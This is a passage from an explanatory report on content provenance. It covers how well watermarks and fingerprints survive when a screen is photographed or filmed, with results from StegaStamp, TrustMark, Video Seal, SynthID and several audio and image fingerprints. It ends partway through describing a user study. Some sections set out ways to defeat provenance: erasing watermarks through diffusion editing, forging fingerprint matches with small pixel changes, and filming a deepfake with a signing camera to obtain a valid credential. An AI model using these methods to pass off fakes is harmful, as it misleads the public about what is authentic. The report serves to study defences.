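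## Do image and video watermarks survive being photographed or filmed?

Several image watermarks survive being photographed off a screen by a phone held within 40 centimetres. In most physical tests at that range, detectors read more than 95% of the watermark's bits. There is much less evidence that watermarks survive when someone films a news clip on a television across the room, where greater distance, moving pictures and the need to find the screen in the frame all make detection harder.

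### What happens between a screen and a camera

A rectangular screen photographed from off to one side appears as an irregular four-sided shape. A formula with eight parameters, called a homography, maps each point on a flat screen to a point in the photograph. Software can calculate all eight parameters from the positions of the screen's four corners, then reverse the mapping to straighten the picture.

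Straightening the filmed picture can't restore detail the camera never captured. If a television picture 1,920 pixels wide fills half the width of a phone's 1,920-pixel video frame, the phone records it only 960 pixels wide. The finest detail disappears, along with any watermark stored in it. Poor focus and hand movement blur the picture further.

Screens and camera sensors are both grids, and two overlapping grids produce stripes called moiré. If each screen pixel covers 1.05 sensor pixels, the grids realign every 21 sensor pixels, so the stripes repeat at that spacing. The stripes can be far stronger than a watermark, and software that blurs them away may blur the watermark too.

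Screens, printers and cameras also reproduce colours differently, and cameras adjust their exposure automatically. A lamp reflected in the screen brightens the dark areas and reduces contrast. If the picture's range of brightness halves, a watermark that changed pixel values by 2 out of 255 changes them by only 1.

Video adds timing problems. European television often shows 25 frames a second, while phones commonly record 30. Each broadcast frame stays on the screen for 40 milliseconds, so a phone that exposes each frame for 20 milliseconds will blend two broadcast frames about half the time. Blending can scramble a watermark that changes from frame to frame, but it does little harm to one that repeats the same pattern. Most phone sensors also read their rows one after another, an effect called rolling shutter, so the top of a phone's frame may show one broadcast frame and the bottom the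 next. A flickering screen can also leave dark bands.

The phone then reduces noise, sharpens edges, steadies the video by shifting and cropping each frame, and compresses the result. Noise reduction is a particular risk, as it is for audio watermarks.

A print doesn't flicker, but printers make colours from tiny dots of ink and can't reproduce every colour a screen can. Paper may also bend, and a homography can't straighten a curved page.

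A screenshot avoids all of these problems because the device copies pixel values from its own memory. The screenshot loses the credential, but the watermark usually has to survive only scaling and compression. The main difficulty comes when the screenshot includes an app's buttons and text, because the detector then has to find the picture before it can read the watermark.

### How StegaStamp learned to survive a camera

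Tancik, Mildenhall and Ng (2019), in *StegaStamp*, wanted people to be able to point a phone at an ordinary photograph and open a web link, as they would with a QR code. Their system became a model for later work because it learned to survive cameras entirely from simulated photographs. During training, each picture goes through these steps:

1. An encoder network takes a picture of 400 by 400 pixels and a 100-bit payload, calculates a faint pattern and adds it to the picture.
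2. Software moves each corner by up to 40 pixels, a tenth of the picture's width, to imitate a camera held at an angle.
3. It blurs the picture to imitate hand movement and poor focus.
4. It shifts the colours, changes the brightness and contrast, and adds random noise.
5. It applies JPEG compression at a random quality between 50 and 100.
6. A decoder network estimates the 100 bits.

JPEG's rounding causes a problem in training, so the team replaced any number between −0.5 and 0.5 with its cube. The result is close to zero (0.4 becomes 0.064) but still changes when the input does.

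Training starts without distortions and adds them gradually. Changes in perspective increase most slowly because they disrupt learning the most. At first the encoder also has no penalty for visible changes, so the networks can learn to pass a message before they learn to hide it. The encoder tended to put distracting patterns along the edges of pictures, perhaps to help the decoder find its position, so the team added an extra penalty for changes there.

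In a real photograph, another network first marks the areas that seem to contain a StegaStamp. Software fits a four-sided shape around each area, uses a homography to turn it back into a square, and passes the square to the decoder. The payload contains 56 bits of information and 40 bits for error correction, which can recover the message if more than 95% of the bits are right. The 56 bits can encode about 72 quadrillion identifiers.

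Tancik and colleagues tested the system by reproducing 105 marked pictures on each of three printers and three screens, then photographing them with each of three cameras. Across the 1,890 photographs, the decoder read an average of 98.7% of the bits correctly. The table shows the average for each combination.

| Print or screen | Webcam | Phone | DSLR camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise printer | 95.9 | 96.8 | 97.0 |
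| Consumer printer | 98.1 | 99.0 | 99.3 |
| Commercial press | 99.2 | 99.3 | 99.5 |
| Monitor | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.8 |
| Laptop | 99.1 | 99.7 | 99.8 |
| Phone screen | 97.7 | 99.2 | 99.8 |

The choice of printer mattered more than the choice of camera. Averages also hide some failures. With the enterprise printer, the worst 5% of pictures had at least 12 wrong bits regardless of camera, which was too many for the error correction to repair. A test that compares the decoded bits with an expected payload and requires 74 matches would still have accepted nearly all of those pictures.

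These results come from good conditions. The team worked in a darkroom with fixed lighting, took the photographs of prints from a tripod, and cropped every photograph by hand. In handheld phone videos, the decoder regularly read more than 90% of the bits once the software had found the print, but the software missed it in some frames. The developers describe finding the print as the main bottleneck.

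A decoder needs only one good frame to find and read a video's watermark, so a longer clip gives it more chances to succeed. Each extra frame also adds a chance of a false match. If a decoder reads random bits from an unmarked picture, an error-correcting code with 40 check bits that repairs up to five errors should accept about 6 readings in 100,000. Over the 600 frames of a 20-second clip, the chance of at least one false identifier could reach 3.5%. Checking identifiers against a registry would remove almost all of these errors, because an identifier picked at random from 72 quadrillion possibilities is very unlikely to be registered.

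The developers also trained versions on only some of the distortions and tested them by photographing printed images with a phone. The version trained on every distortion read 99% of the bits. The version trained on only perspective and blur read 89%, and the one trained on only colour changes, noise and JPEG compression did no better than chance. Geometric distortion therefore matters for camera watermarks much as echo does for audio watermarks, and a good JPEG score is little evidence that a watermark will survive being photographed.

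Light Field Messaging, an earlier method, learned instead from a dataset of more than a million real photographs taken with 25 pairs of screens and cameras. In the StegaStamp comparison, it read 93% of the bits from a screen but only 61% from a print, which shows the limits of this approach.

### Why later tests disagree

Researchers have since proposed many watermarks for photographed screens and usually compare them with StegaStamp and with PIMoG, a method that simulates perspective, uneven light, moiré and noise. *Sim-to-Real* (2025) tested its method, S2R, from 20 to 40 centimetres, with the camera facing the screen directly. *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* (2026) tested its method, CoMSMark, at similar distances and at angles of up to 40 degrees. *NiMark* (2026) used a laptop and a Samsung phone.

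All three include results at 30 centimetres, but their error rates for the same methods differ greatly.

| Test at 30 cm | StegaStamp, wrong bits | PIMoG, wrong bits | S2R, wrong bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Sim-to-Real* | 4.6% | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| *NiMark* | 1.1% | 6.9% | 3.5% |
| *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* | 0.14% | 1.6% | – |

StegaStamp's highest error rate is about 33 times its lowest. PIMoG beats StegaStamp in one test and does much worse in the other two. Differences in screen, phone, pictures, cropping and watermark strength could all contribute to this variation, so a difference of one or two percentage points between papers doesn't show which watermark is better. Each test also comes from researchers presenting a rival method, who may have tuned their own more carefully.

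Photographing an image from a moderate angle usually does little damage to its watermark. In the *NiMark* test, turning the camera 30 degrees to the right raised StegaStamp's error rate only from 1.1% to 1.3%. S2R's rate rose from 3.5% to 6.7%, and that of an older method, SRWSS, from 12% to 23%. The paper's new method had the lowest error rate, 0.46%, but it works more like a fingerprint than a watermark, because it adds nothing to the picture and the identifying information has to come from a record kept elsewhere.

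Watermarks seem to be harder to recover from photographs taken in less controlled conditions. *TIACam* (2026) tested pictures on several monitors with several phones and varied backgrounds, and reports that StegaStamp and PIMoG degraded substantially. *Robust Invisible Hyperlinks in Physical Photographs Based on 3D Rendering Attacks* (2019) had already argued that StegaStamp's simple simulation may fail under varied lighting and shadows. Its own watermark, trained on 3D renderings, reportedly outperformed StegaStamp in many physical scenes. Neither finding proves that StegaStamp would fail in a living room, but both are reasons to distrust scores measured in a darkroom.

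### Filming a television across a room

The size of the picture in the frame matters more than the camera's distance, so a test at 30 centimetres is closer to filming a television than it sounds. A 55-inch television is about 3.5 times as wide as a 16-inch laptop, so filming the television from 2.5 metres produces a picture about as large as filming the laptop from 70 centimetres. Seventy centimetres is still almost twice the greatest distance in the laptop-scale tests.

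*Revelio* (2025) hides 16 bits in a video so that a phone app can read them from the screen. Its developers tested it on an animation, a Netflix series, a YouTube video and a dark film scene, from 1 to 2.5 metres away and without the phone's zoom. A trial counted as successful only if the app recovered all 16 bits. Errors increased at 2.25 metres and beyond because the software no longer located the edges of the screen accurately, so the straightened picture was slightly out of place. The developers suggest using zoom and training the screen-locating network at greater distances.

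Difficulty locating the picture also limited StegaStamp, so better software for finding screens might extend the range of several watermarks without making them more visible. But someone using Revelio wants the phone to read the hidden data and can move closer to the screen, while a platform has to use whatever clip it receives, after the phone and perhaps a messaging app have compressed it.

Film studios have dealt with people filming screens for longer. Their joint Digital Cinema Initiatives specification calls for equipment at each cinema to add a forensic watermark during the screening. If someone films the screen with a camcorder, investigators can use the watermark to find out where and when. The watermark needs 19 bits to identify the equipment and 16 to record the time to the nearest quarter of an hour, and the specification allows five minutes to deliver all 35.

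That is about 0.12 bits a second, even slower than the Cinavia soundtrack watermark, so a 20-second clip would contain only two or three bits. Investigators can also spend days on one case and compare the recording with the studio's own copy of the film, which helps them separate the watermark from the picture. The specification sets a requirement but includes no measured survival rate, so it is weak evidence that a similar watermark would work for news. It does suggest that designers who expected camcorders chose a very small payload and a long observation time.

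### TrustMark and Video Seal in simulated recapture

In the October 2026 benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues put TrustMark watermarks in images and altered copies of them in 35 ways, including simulated recapture. They recovered the 61-bit identifier exactly from 62% of all the copies. TrustMark survived simulated recapture better than DINOv2-S, a fingerprint they tested on the same copies. But a rotation of only 5 degrees moved the watermark out of the positions TrustMark's decoder checks.

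A person can easily tilt a phone by 5 degrees, so a real photograph would probably need straightening before TrustMark could read the watermark. The simulation also leaves out moiré, reflections and rolling shutter. Its result is encouraging for blur, noise and mild perspective, but it doesn't show that TrustMark works on a photograph of a television.

TrustMark failed the benchmark's screenshot test, in which software pasted the image into a template resembling a phone screen. It also failed when the image appeared at half size on top of another photograph. Ordinary resizing and compression rarely harm TrustMark, so it probably failed because its decoder processed the whole screenshot instead of just the picture inside it. Cropping the screenshot to the picture, either by hand or with a network that locates it, like StegaStamp's, might solve much of the problem.

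In a test on 3,000 copies of 120 five-second video clips, Video Seal passed the expected-payload test on 92% of the copies but missed a few of the simulated screen recordings. A platform would need to recover all 256 bits exactly, which rarely happens after compression.

Video Seal also failed when a clip appeared at half size over another video. Filming a television from across a room creates a similar problem, because the screen fills only part of the frame. Detectors for both watermarks would therefore need to find the screen reliably before their scores meant much for recapture.

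### What is known about SynthID

*SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google had put its SynthID watermark into more than ten billion images and video frames. The system adds the watermark after an AI model has produced the picture, so it works with any image generator. A detector first checks whether a watermark is present, and the system treats reading the payload as a separate problem.

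The SynthID paper aims for a watermark that survives everyday changes, such as compression, basic geometric changes and image effects. SynthID-O, a version available to Google's partners, performed better than the other watermarks in the comparison on picture quality and on robustness averaged over many changes. That average doesn't establish how well SynthID survives being photographed or filmed, because an average can hide a weakness against one particular change, as TrustMark's results show. When the paper appeared, only trusted testers could use the verification service, which limited what outsiders could check.

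Gowal and colleagues set every detector in the comparison to flag 0.1% of unmarked images, so a platform checking a million unmarked uploads would wrongly flag about a thousand. The researchers expect detectors to check most of the content that people share online. Deployment at that scale would need a stricter threshold, and detectors would then miss more of the watermarks that a camera had weakened.

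A watermark that often fails can still be useful for statistics. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) argues that AI watermarks are better suited to measuring how much synthetic content a platform carries than to judging single items, and compares this with testing wastewater to track a disease. Suppose a tenth of the AI images on a platform are photographs of screens, and the detector misses half of those but no other AI images. An estimate of the total would be 5% too low, but a user who checked one of the photographs would have an even chance of finding out that it was AI-generated.

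### Comparing the tests

| Source | Watermark | Type of test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tancik and colleagues | StegaStamp, 100 bits | Physical | 18 combinations of equipment, cropped by hand | 98.7% of bits correct |
| *Sim-to-Real* | S2R and three others | Physical | 20 to 40 cm, facing the screen | 95.3 to 98.9% of bits correct |
| *NiMark* | NiMark and four others | Physical | 30 cm, or at an angle of 30° | 77.0 to 99.5% of bits correct |
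| *Screen-Conditioned Watermarking Against Multi-Screen Collusion Attacks* | CoMSMark and four others | Physical | 20 to 40 cm, up to 40° | 98.4 to 100% of bits correct |
| *Revelio* | Video, 16 bits | Physical | 1 to 2.5 m | Exact recovery, with errors rising from 2.25 m |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | TrustMark, 61 bits | Simulated | 35 alterations | 62% exact recovery |
| Kazempourradi and colleagues | Video Seal, 256 bits | Simulated | 24 alterations | 92% passed the expected-payload test |

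The last two results average over many alterations, most of them unrelated to cameras, so they aren't recapture survival rates. The physical tests of still pictures report bit accuracy, which gives higher figures than exact recovery would.

### The price of a watermark that a camera can read

StegaStamp buys its robustness with visibility. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures how far a marked picture differs from the original. For pixel values from 0 to 255,

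PSNR = 20 log₁₀(255 / d),

where d is the typical difference, calculated as the root mean square. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. StegaStamp's 100-bit version has a PSNR of 28.5 decibels, which corresponds to a difference of about 10 levels. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured 42.1 decibels for TrustMark-Q at its default strength, or about 2 levels. The studies used different pictures, but the gap is too large for that to explain it. StegaStamp's developers say its pattern is sometimes noticeable in large smooth areas, such as a clear sky.

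A larger payload makes the pattern even stronger. The developers trained versions with a target of at least 95% bit accuracy. The typical difference from the original image was about 8 levels for 50 bits, 12 for 150 and 21 for 200. They chose 100 bits because 50 would allow fewer than a billion identifiers after error correction, and the damage at 150 was much easier to see.

Information theory gives a limit on how much a damaged payload can carry. If a channel flips each bit independently with probability p, the most information that each bit can convey is

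C = 1 + p log₂ p + (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

StegaStamp's average error rate is 1.3% of bits, and at that rate a 100-bit watermark can carry at most 90 bits of information. The limit falls to 71 bits at an error rate of 5%, 28 at 20%, and 3 at 40%. A broadcaster that needs a 50-bit identifier could therefore use a 100-bit watermark at an error rate of 5%, but no error-correcting code would make it reliable at 20%.

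Better design can improve the trade-off between visibility and robustness. In the *NiMark* comparison, S2R changed pixels by about 2 levels and StegaStamp by about 6, yet S2R had only 3.5% of its bits wrong. Video offers another way to improve the trade-off, because a broadcaster can repeat one payload in every frame and a detector can combine the frames. Averaging nine frames would triple the watermark's strength relative to the noise if their errors were independent. The gain would be smaller in a static shot, where the same difficult background appears in every frame.

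### Why AI editing can erase a watermark

A diffusion model, the kind of AI system behind many image generators, can remove a watermark by redrawing the picture. To edit an existing picture, the system typically mixes it with random noise and then removes the noise in steps, guided by what it has learned about natural images. The mixing follows

x′ = √a · x + √(1 − a) · ε,

where x is the marked picture, ε is the noise, and a falls from 1 towards 0 as the edit becomes stronger. The watermark's power relative to the noise is proportional to a / (1 − a). This factor is 9 when a is 0.9, 1 when a is 0.5 and about 0.1 when a is 0.1. Large shapes remain recognisable through the noise, but a faint pattern does not, and the model fills in natural-looking texture where the pattern used to be.

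In *Editing Away the Evidence*, Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026) derive limits on how much of a payload can survive this process. They argue that routine edits, such as brightening a picture or removing a blemish, can unintentionally destroy a watermark. Their paper explains this loss but does not measure it, since the results in its tables are hypothetical. They cite experimental support from Zhao and colleagues (2024), who showed that regenerating a picture can remove watermarks hidden in its pixels while the picture still looks much the same.

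Someone who films a dim television and then cleans up the clip with an AI tool could lose a watermark that had survived filming. Qi and colleagues recommend building watermarks into the generation process or tying them to a picture's meaning instead of its fine texture. The first approach works only for AI images, so it wouldn't help a broadcaster mark real footage.

### What the impossibility theorem leaves open

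Zhang, Edelman and colleagues proved in 2023 that strong watermarks for AI-generated content are impossible under certain assumptions. They call a watermark strong if nobody with realistic computing power can remove it without noticeably reducing the quality of the content. Their theorem assumes that an attacker can judge whether a changed picture is still a good response to the original request, and can make small random changes that often preserve quality. It also assumes that enough of these changes can lead from one good picture to almost any other.

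Under those assumptions, an attacker who keeps changing a picture and rejects changes that reduce its quality will end up with a nearly random choice from all the good pictures. To avoid constant false matches, a useful detector must rarely report a watermark in such a picture, so it will probably miss the watermark in the attacker's version too. The attacker doesn't need to know the secret key or how the watermark works.

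News footage fits these assumptions less well than a generated illustration. Many different pictures can satisfy a request for a sunset, but an interview with another person's face is no longer a copy of the original. An attacker would have to accept only pictures that still showed the same event, so fewer of the random changes would be usable. The theorem doesn't settle whether those changes would still be enough to remove the watermark, although the results on diffusion models suggest that altering fine texture alone gives an attacker plenty of freedom.

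The theorem also doesn't cover ordinary recapture. Someone who films a screen makes one set of changes and isn't searching for a version without the watermark. A watermark that isn't strong in the theorem's sense can therefore still survive nearly every photograph, as StegaStamp did in the darkroom.

Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues (2025), in *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark*, study this more modest goal of surviving natural changes. They found no existing system that survives such changes, lets anyone check the watermark, and prevents forgery, but they prove that one could exist if its components were good enough. In their design, a publisher computes a compact description of a picture, signs it, and hides the description and signature in the picture as a watermark. Anyone can extract the two, verify the signature, and compare the hidden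 description with a new one computed from the picture. If a forger copied the watermark onto a different picture, the descriptions wouldn't match.

The main obstacle is that current software for computing such descriptions is easy to fool, because an attacker can alter an unrelated picture until its description matches. Size is also an obstacle when the watermark has to survive being photographed. A 512-bit signature is five times the length of StegaStamp's payload, and StegaStamp's watermark was already badly visible at 200 bits. A watermark that a phone can capture from a screen can therefore hold an identifier but not a signature.

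## Can a fingerprint find the original after the mark is gone?

A fingerprint, especially an audio one, can often identify a re-recorded clip after its watermark has become unreadable. In the October 2026 benchmark, the best audio fingerprint ranked the right original first for every simulated re-recording. The main weakness is false matches, which become more common as the registry grows.

The registry stores each item's fingerprint with the address of its credential. A platform that receives a phone recording computes the recording's fingerprint, searches the registry for the closest entry, and fetches that entry's credential if the match is close enough.

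### Matching sound by its loudest peaks

Wang (2003), in *An Industrial-Strength Audio Search Algorithm*, describes the method behind Shazam, a service that names a song from a phone recording:

1. Software measures how strong each frequency is at each moment. It keeps only the peaks, the points that are stronger than everything around them, and discards how loud they were.
2. It pairs each peak with several that follow shortly afterwards. The two frequencies and the time between them form a 32-bit code.
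3. The registry stores each code with the name of the track and the time when the pair occurs.
4. The software computes codes from the recording and looks them up. For each match, it subtracts the time in the recording from the time in the registered track.
5. It counts how many matches with the same track give the same difference. A high count means the recording comes from that track.

If a 20-second clip starts 754 seconds into a half-hour news programme, a pair of peaks 3 seconds into the clip matches a pair 757 seconds into the programme, and a pair at 11 seconds matches one at 765. In both matches, the programme time minus the clip time is 754 seconds, whereas accidental matches give differences scattered across the half hour. The platform can also use this difference to locate the clip in the programme and play the official version alongside it.

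Pairing peaks makes the search faster because far fewer pairs than single peaks match by accident. Wang estimates that it speeds up the search about 10,000 times for ten times the storage. The drawback is that both peaks in a pair have to survive. If each peak has a 20% chance, a pair has only a 4% chance. But if the software pairs each peak with ten others, the chance that a peak survives along with at least one partner is

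0.2 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰) = 0.18,

which is almost as good as using single peaks. Wang reports that 1 to 2% of the codes can be enough to identify a badly damaged 15-second sample.

Loudspeakers and microphones change the balance between high and low frequencies but usually preserve the peaks. The method also uses the programme's own sound, which has about 540 times the power of AudioSeal's watermark. Wang mixed music with noise from a pub and searched a database of 10,000 tracks. With 15-second samples, the method recognised half of them when the noise was 9 decibels louder than the music, or 3 decibels louder if the mixture also went through a mobile phone codec.

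### Reducing a picture to 256 bits

PDQ, a perceptual hash from Meta, describes the broad pattern of light and dark in a picture. Software converts the picture to greyscale, smooths it and shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels. It then expresses the result as a sum of wave patterns and keeps the 256 broadest. Each pattern gives one bit, which is 1 if the picture contains more of that pattern than the median and 0 otherwise.

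Software compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their PDQ fingerprints. Unrelated pictures differ in about half of the 256 bits. A compressed copy differs from the original in very few, because compression mostly removes fine detail that PDQ doesn't use.

Cropping is much more damaging. The remaining part of the picture expands to fill the 64-by-64 grid, so nearly all the wave patterns change. When Kazempourradi and colleagues kept the central 70% of each side, PDQ never ranked the right original first. DINOv2-S, a general-purpose neural network that represents a picture as a list of 384 numbers, ranked the right original first for 91% of the cropped pictures. It depends less on exactly where things are in the frame.

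### Results after simulated re-recording and recapture

The table shows how often the right original was the closest match in the benchmark's simulations. The audio registry held 6,350 items and the video registry 443 clips.

| Fingerprint | What it compares | Simulated recording | Right original ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromaprint | Codes for successive moments of sound | Loudspeaker to microphone | 45% |
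| audfprint | Pairs of spectral peaks | Loudspeaker to microphone | 85% |
| NMFP | Neural descriptions of one-second segments | Loudspeaker to microphone | 100% |
| vPDQ | Share of frames with a close PDQ hash | Screen | 0% |
| TMK+PDQF | PDQ features combined over time | Screen | 99% |
| DINOv2-S | Neural descriptions averaged over the clip | Screen | 95% |

Chromaprint probably does worse than audfprint because noise and echo affect every moment of a recording. To find candidates, the benchmark's version requires 20 bits of a code to match exactly. If each bit independently has a 20% chance of being flipped by re-recording, about 1.2% of codes match, or two or three of the roughly 220 in a typical track. At 30%, fewer than one in a thousand match, and the search will usually find nothing. Audfprint's peak pairs fail more gradually, because noise can add false peaks without removing all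 the real ones. *E4896 Music Signal Processing* (Ellis, 2013), a lecture by audfprint's developer, calls this kind of fingerprint highly tolerant of added noise.

NMFP was trained to handle room acoustics in much the same way as the DeAR watermark. In *Enhancing Neural Audio Fingerprint Robustness to Audio Degradation for Music Identification*, Araz, Cortès-Sebastià and colleagues (2025) trained the network to give similar descriptions to clean music and to copies with added noise, room echo and microphone effects. The added echo included sounds from just before each segment, which earlier training had left out.

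The researchers also tested NMFP on real recordings that people had made with smartphones and digital recorders in places such as bars, nightclubs and concert halls. With ten seconds of sound, it ranked the right track first 84.6% of the time, compared with 95.6% on simulated recordings. With one second, the figure for real recordings was 63.9%. The results on real recordings may be somewhat optimistic, because another fingerprinting system had identified the tracks before people checked them, so recordings too poor for any fingerprint to match may have been left out. NMFP's training and both tests used music, so its performance on a re-recorded interview is less certain.

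The two PDQ-based video methods use frames differently. In the benchmark, vPDQ counted a frame as a match only if its 256-bit fingerprint differed from a registered frame's by at most 31 bits. If filming a screen changes 40 bits in every frame, the score is zero, even though unrelated frames would differ by about 128. TMK+PDQF combines features from all the frames before comparing clips, so partial resemblances across many frames can add up. It stores about 263 kilobytes for a five-second clip, compared with vPDQ's 157 bytes.

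For still images, DINOv2-S did worse than TrustMark in simulated recapture, and a real photo of a screen that also shows the room would probably be harder. When the team placed a picture at half size on top of another photograph, the best fingerprint ranked the original first in only 58% of cases, and PDQ and the other perceptual hashes never did. Fingerprints therefore need the same screen-finding step as watermarks.

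The closest entry may be wrong, so a real service needs a threshold below which it reports no match. The percentages above don't account for that threshold. Across all the audio alterations, audfprint ranked the original first for 85% of copies, but only 66% also passed a threshold intended to give a false match for 1% of unregistered recordings.

### Using a watermark and a fingerprint together

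Kazempourradi and colleagues also watermarked registered items, altered the copies, and tried both techniques on each one.

| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint | Watermark succeeded | Fingerprint succeeded | At least one succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | TrustMark | DINOv2-S | 62% | 61% | 69% |
| Audio | AudioSeal | Chromaprint | 24% | 67% | 71% |
| Video | Video Seal | ISCC Video-Code | 92% | 62% | 92% |

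The video watermark had an easier task than the others, because it only had to pass the expected-payload test, not return an exact identifier.

The image watermark, the fingerprint or both succeeded on 69% of copies. If the two had failed independently, the figure would have been 85%, but many alterations defeated both. Both failed on large crops, rotations of 15 degrees or more, screenshots, and pictures placed on top of another photograph. In audio, both failed after changes in pitch, tempo or speed, and in video, when the clip appeared at half size over another one.

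The fingerprint still helped with some images that the watermark missed, such as those with added borders or a 5-degree rotation. A stronger image fingerprint, which won a 2021 copy-detection contest, raised the combined figure to 78%. However, its developers trained it on data licensed only for non-commercial use, so the benchmark doesn't recommend it for commercial services.

All these figures are averages over alterations the researchers chose. A platform that receives mostly recompressed files would do much better, and one that receives mostly screenshots would do much worse.

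Some audio fingerprints can survive changes in pitch and speed. Codes made from pairs of peaks fail because they contain the peaks' actual frequencies and the time gap between them, which these changes alter. Sonnleitner and Widmer's *Robust Quad-Based Audio Fingerprinting* describes a method that uses groups of four peaks and records their positions relative to one another, as astronomers do when they identify a patch of sky from an image of unknown scale. The relative positions stay the same when the sound is stretched, and the method can also work out how much it was stretched. For a predictable change, such as European television's traditional 4% speed-up of films, a broadcaster could instead register both versions.

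### Why large registries return wrong matches

If a registry has N items and each comparison has an average probability p of a false match, a search for an unregistered item should produce

N × p

false matches on average. With ten million items and a rate of one in ten million, that is one false match per search. If the errors were independent, about 63% of searches would return at least one wrong item.

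| Items in registry | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 10 | 1 |

A service with ten million items would need a false-match rate of one in a billion comparisons to keep false matches below 1% of searches. The image benchmark used about 2.7 billion comparisons to set its thresholds, so that rate would produce only about three false matches, too few to measure it reliably. The evidence for video is much weaker. The strictest rate the video benchmark could measure was one in 10,000. At that rate, each search of a registry of ten million clips would return 1,000 false matches.

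A stricter threshold also misses more real copies. When Kazempourradi and colleagues lowered the false-match rate from one in 10 million to one in 100 million, the share of altered images that DINOv2-S identified fell from 61% to 57%. A platform could avoid some of this loss by searching a smaller registry first, such as the past week's broadcasts for a clip that appears to show yesterday's news.

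### Near-copies cause most of the errors

The simple formula doesn't account for some pairs of items being much more likely to match than others. The benchmark's images came from a shopping catalogue in which the same artwork appeared on cases for different phones, and the same ring appeared with different stones. The researchers removed these near-copies before calculating their main results. When they left them in and counted them as different items, the share of altered images that DINOv2-S identified fell from 62% to 19%. Both results used a threshold set for false matches in 1% of searches, but with the near-copies included, that threshold had to be so strict that it also rejected most of the real copies.

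Checking each match against the stored original didn't solve the problem, because the software looked for small details that lined up between the two pictures, and near-copies share those details too.

News archives probably contain many near-copies too. Two channels may show the same agency footage with different captions, and a broadcaster may repeat a report with a new introduction. A registry could group these versions and return all their credentials as candidates. Otherwise, it might match the footage correctly but give the viewer the wrong channel's credential.

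### How a watermark can shift a fingerprint

Adding a watermark changes the picture slightly, and some fingerprints are sensitive to that change. After the researchers added the TrustMark watermark, 62% of images no longer matched their unmarked originals under the ISCC Image-Code, a fingerprint from an international standard. Under PDQ, another fingerprint, only 0.3% failed to match.

The likely cause is that the ISCC software trims plain borders before computing its code. A faint watermark in a white background can make the border no longer plain, so the software trims a different amount and the rest of the picture changes size. The ISCC code identified 19% of altered copies when the registry held fingerprints of the unmarked originals, compared with 47% when the registry held fingerprints of the watermarked versions. The Content Authenticity Initiative's procedure avoids this problem by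 adding the watermark before computing the fingerprint.

### Should a service rely on fingerprints?

Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprints can't provide high-confidence validation and are better suited to investigators who examine matches by hand. Different pictures can have the same fingerprint, and a small edit can change a picture's meaning without changing its fingerprint much. They also cite the cost of maintaining the database and reviewing matches, and warn that a service may not be able to convert its old fingerprints if it later adopts a better method.

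The fingerprints that are best at recognising altered copies can also be the easiest to forge. Kazempourradi and colleagues altered unrelated pictures to match a chosen registered image, changing each pixel value by at most 4 out of 255. This worked for 87% of pictures against the contest-winning fingerprint, but for only 6% against PDQ, even when they allowed changes of up to 16.

Whether fingerprinting is too expensive depends on the method. Computing DINOv2-S fingerprints for a million images cost about $0.66 in the benchmark, not counting the cost of opening the files. Fingerprints for a year of one television channel, registered in five-second pieces, would take up about one gigabyte with vPDQ but 1.7 terabytes with TMK+PDQF. Paying people to review matches could easily cost more than computing or storing the fingerprints.

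Young and colleagues note that fingerprints can also catch forged watermarks, because a fake with a copied watermark probably won't match the fingerprint on record. They suggest combining all three techniques where the risk of abuse is high.

Kazempourradi and colleagues, who work for a provenance software company, are more willing to use fingerprints in an automated service. But they too say a match should only point to a possible credential, which someone or something must then confirm. The disagreement is therefore mainly about who should see uncertain matches.

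Neither a fingerprint nor a watermark can provide high confidence for a clip filmed off a television, so a fingerprint's uncertainty is a weak reason to prefer a watermark.

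## Can a camera sign a picture of a fake?

If someone displays a fake on a good television and photographs it with a signing camera, the photograph gets a valid credential. In one experiment, people did no better than chance at telling such photographs from real ones. A depth sensor detected most of them in a small test, but it can't help when the fake is a document, a solid prop or a sound recording.

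### What the credential gets right

Suppose someone alters the broadcaster's interview so that the guest appears to admit to a crime. The fake file has no camera credential, so the forger plays it on a television and films the screen with a phone, filling the frame. The phone hashes and signs the new recording. The resulting credential is accurate, because the phone did record that video that evening.

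Everything in this credential is true, but it can mislead viewers. Google labels an ordinary Pixel 10 photo "Media captured with a camera". That label would be just as true of a photo of a deepfake, yet most people would probably take it to mean that the scene was real.

The forged interview would meet one of the two conditions that Young and colleagues set for high confidence, because its credential is attached and valid and the hash matches. They consider a forger who signs a screen capture of an AI image with a stolen certificate, which validators can stop trusting once somebody reports the theft. But in a recapture attack the forger can buy the camera and use it normally, so there is no theft to report.

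Recapture is an old trick. People held printed photos up to early face-recognition systems to impersonate someone else, and *Rebroadcast Attacks* (Fan, Agarwal and Farid, 2018) described how photographing an edited picture gives it the file properties of a camera original. *Scoop* (Liu, Farrukh and colleagues, 2025) explains that forgers didn't need recapture to deceive the public when no pictures had credentials, because they could just post the fake.

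### Which recaptures matter

In a full recapture, everything in the frame comes from the screen or print, while a partial recapture also includes something real. For instance, someone could stand in front of a large television showing a famous square and appear to be there.

Most pictures of screens deceive nobody, since viewers can tell they are looking at a television if its edges are visible. Liu and colleagues call a recapture misleading only when the viewer can't see that there is a screen or print, and malicious only when someone also made the displayed content to deceive. A close-up of a television showing a real football final is misleading because viewers may think the photographer was at the match, but it isn't malicious because the footage is real.

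A detector can look for misleading recaptures, but whether one is malicious depends on what the displayed picture shows and why someone made it. News programmes often put presenters in front of large screens, so a detector that treated every screen as an attack would flag many legitimate broadcasts.

### Can people tell?

The Scoop team recruited 43 adults at the University of California, Irvine. Each looked at 16 photos on a 14-inch laptop, eight of real scenes and eight of pictures shown on large, high-quality televisions. In the survey, the team explained what a recapture was and asked participants whether each photo was one.

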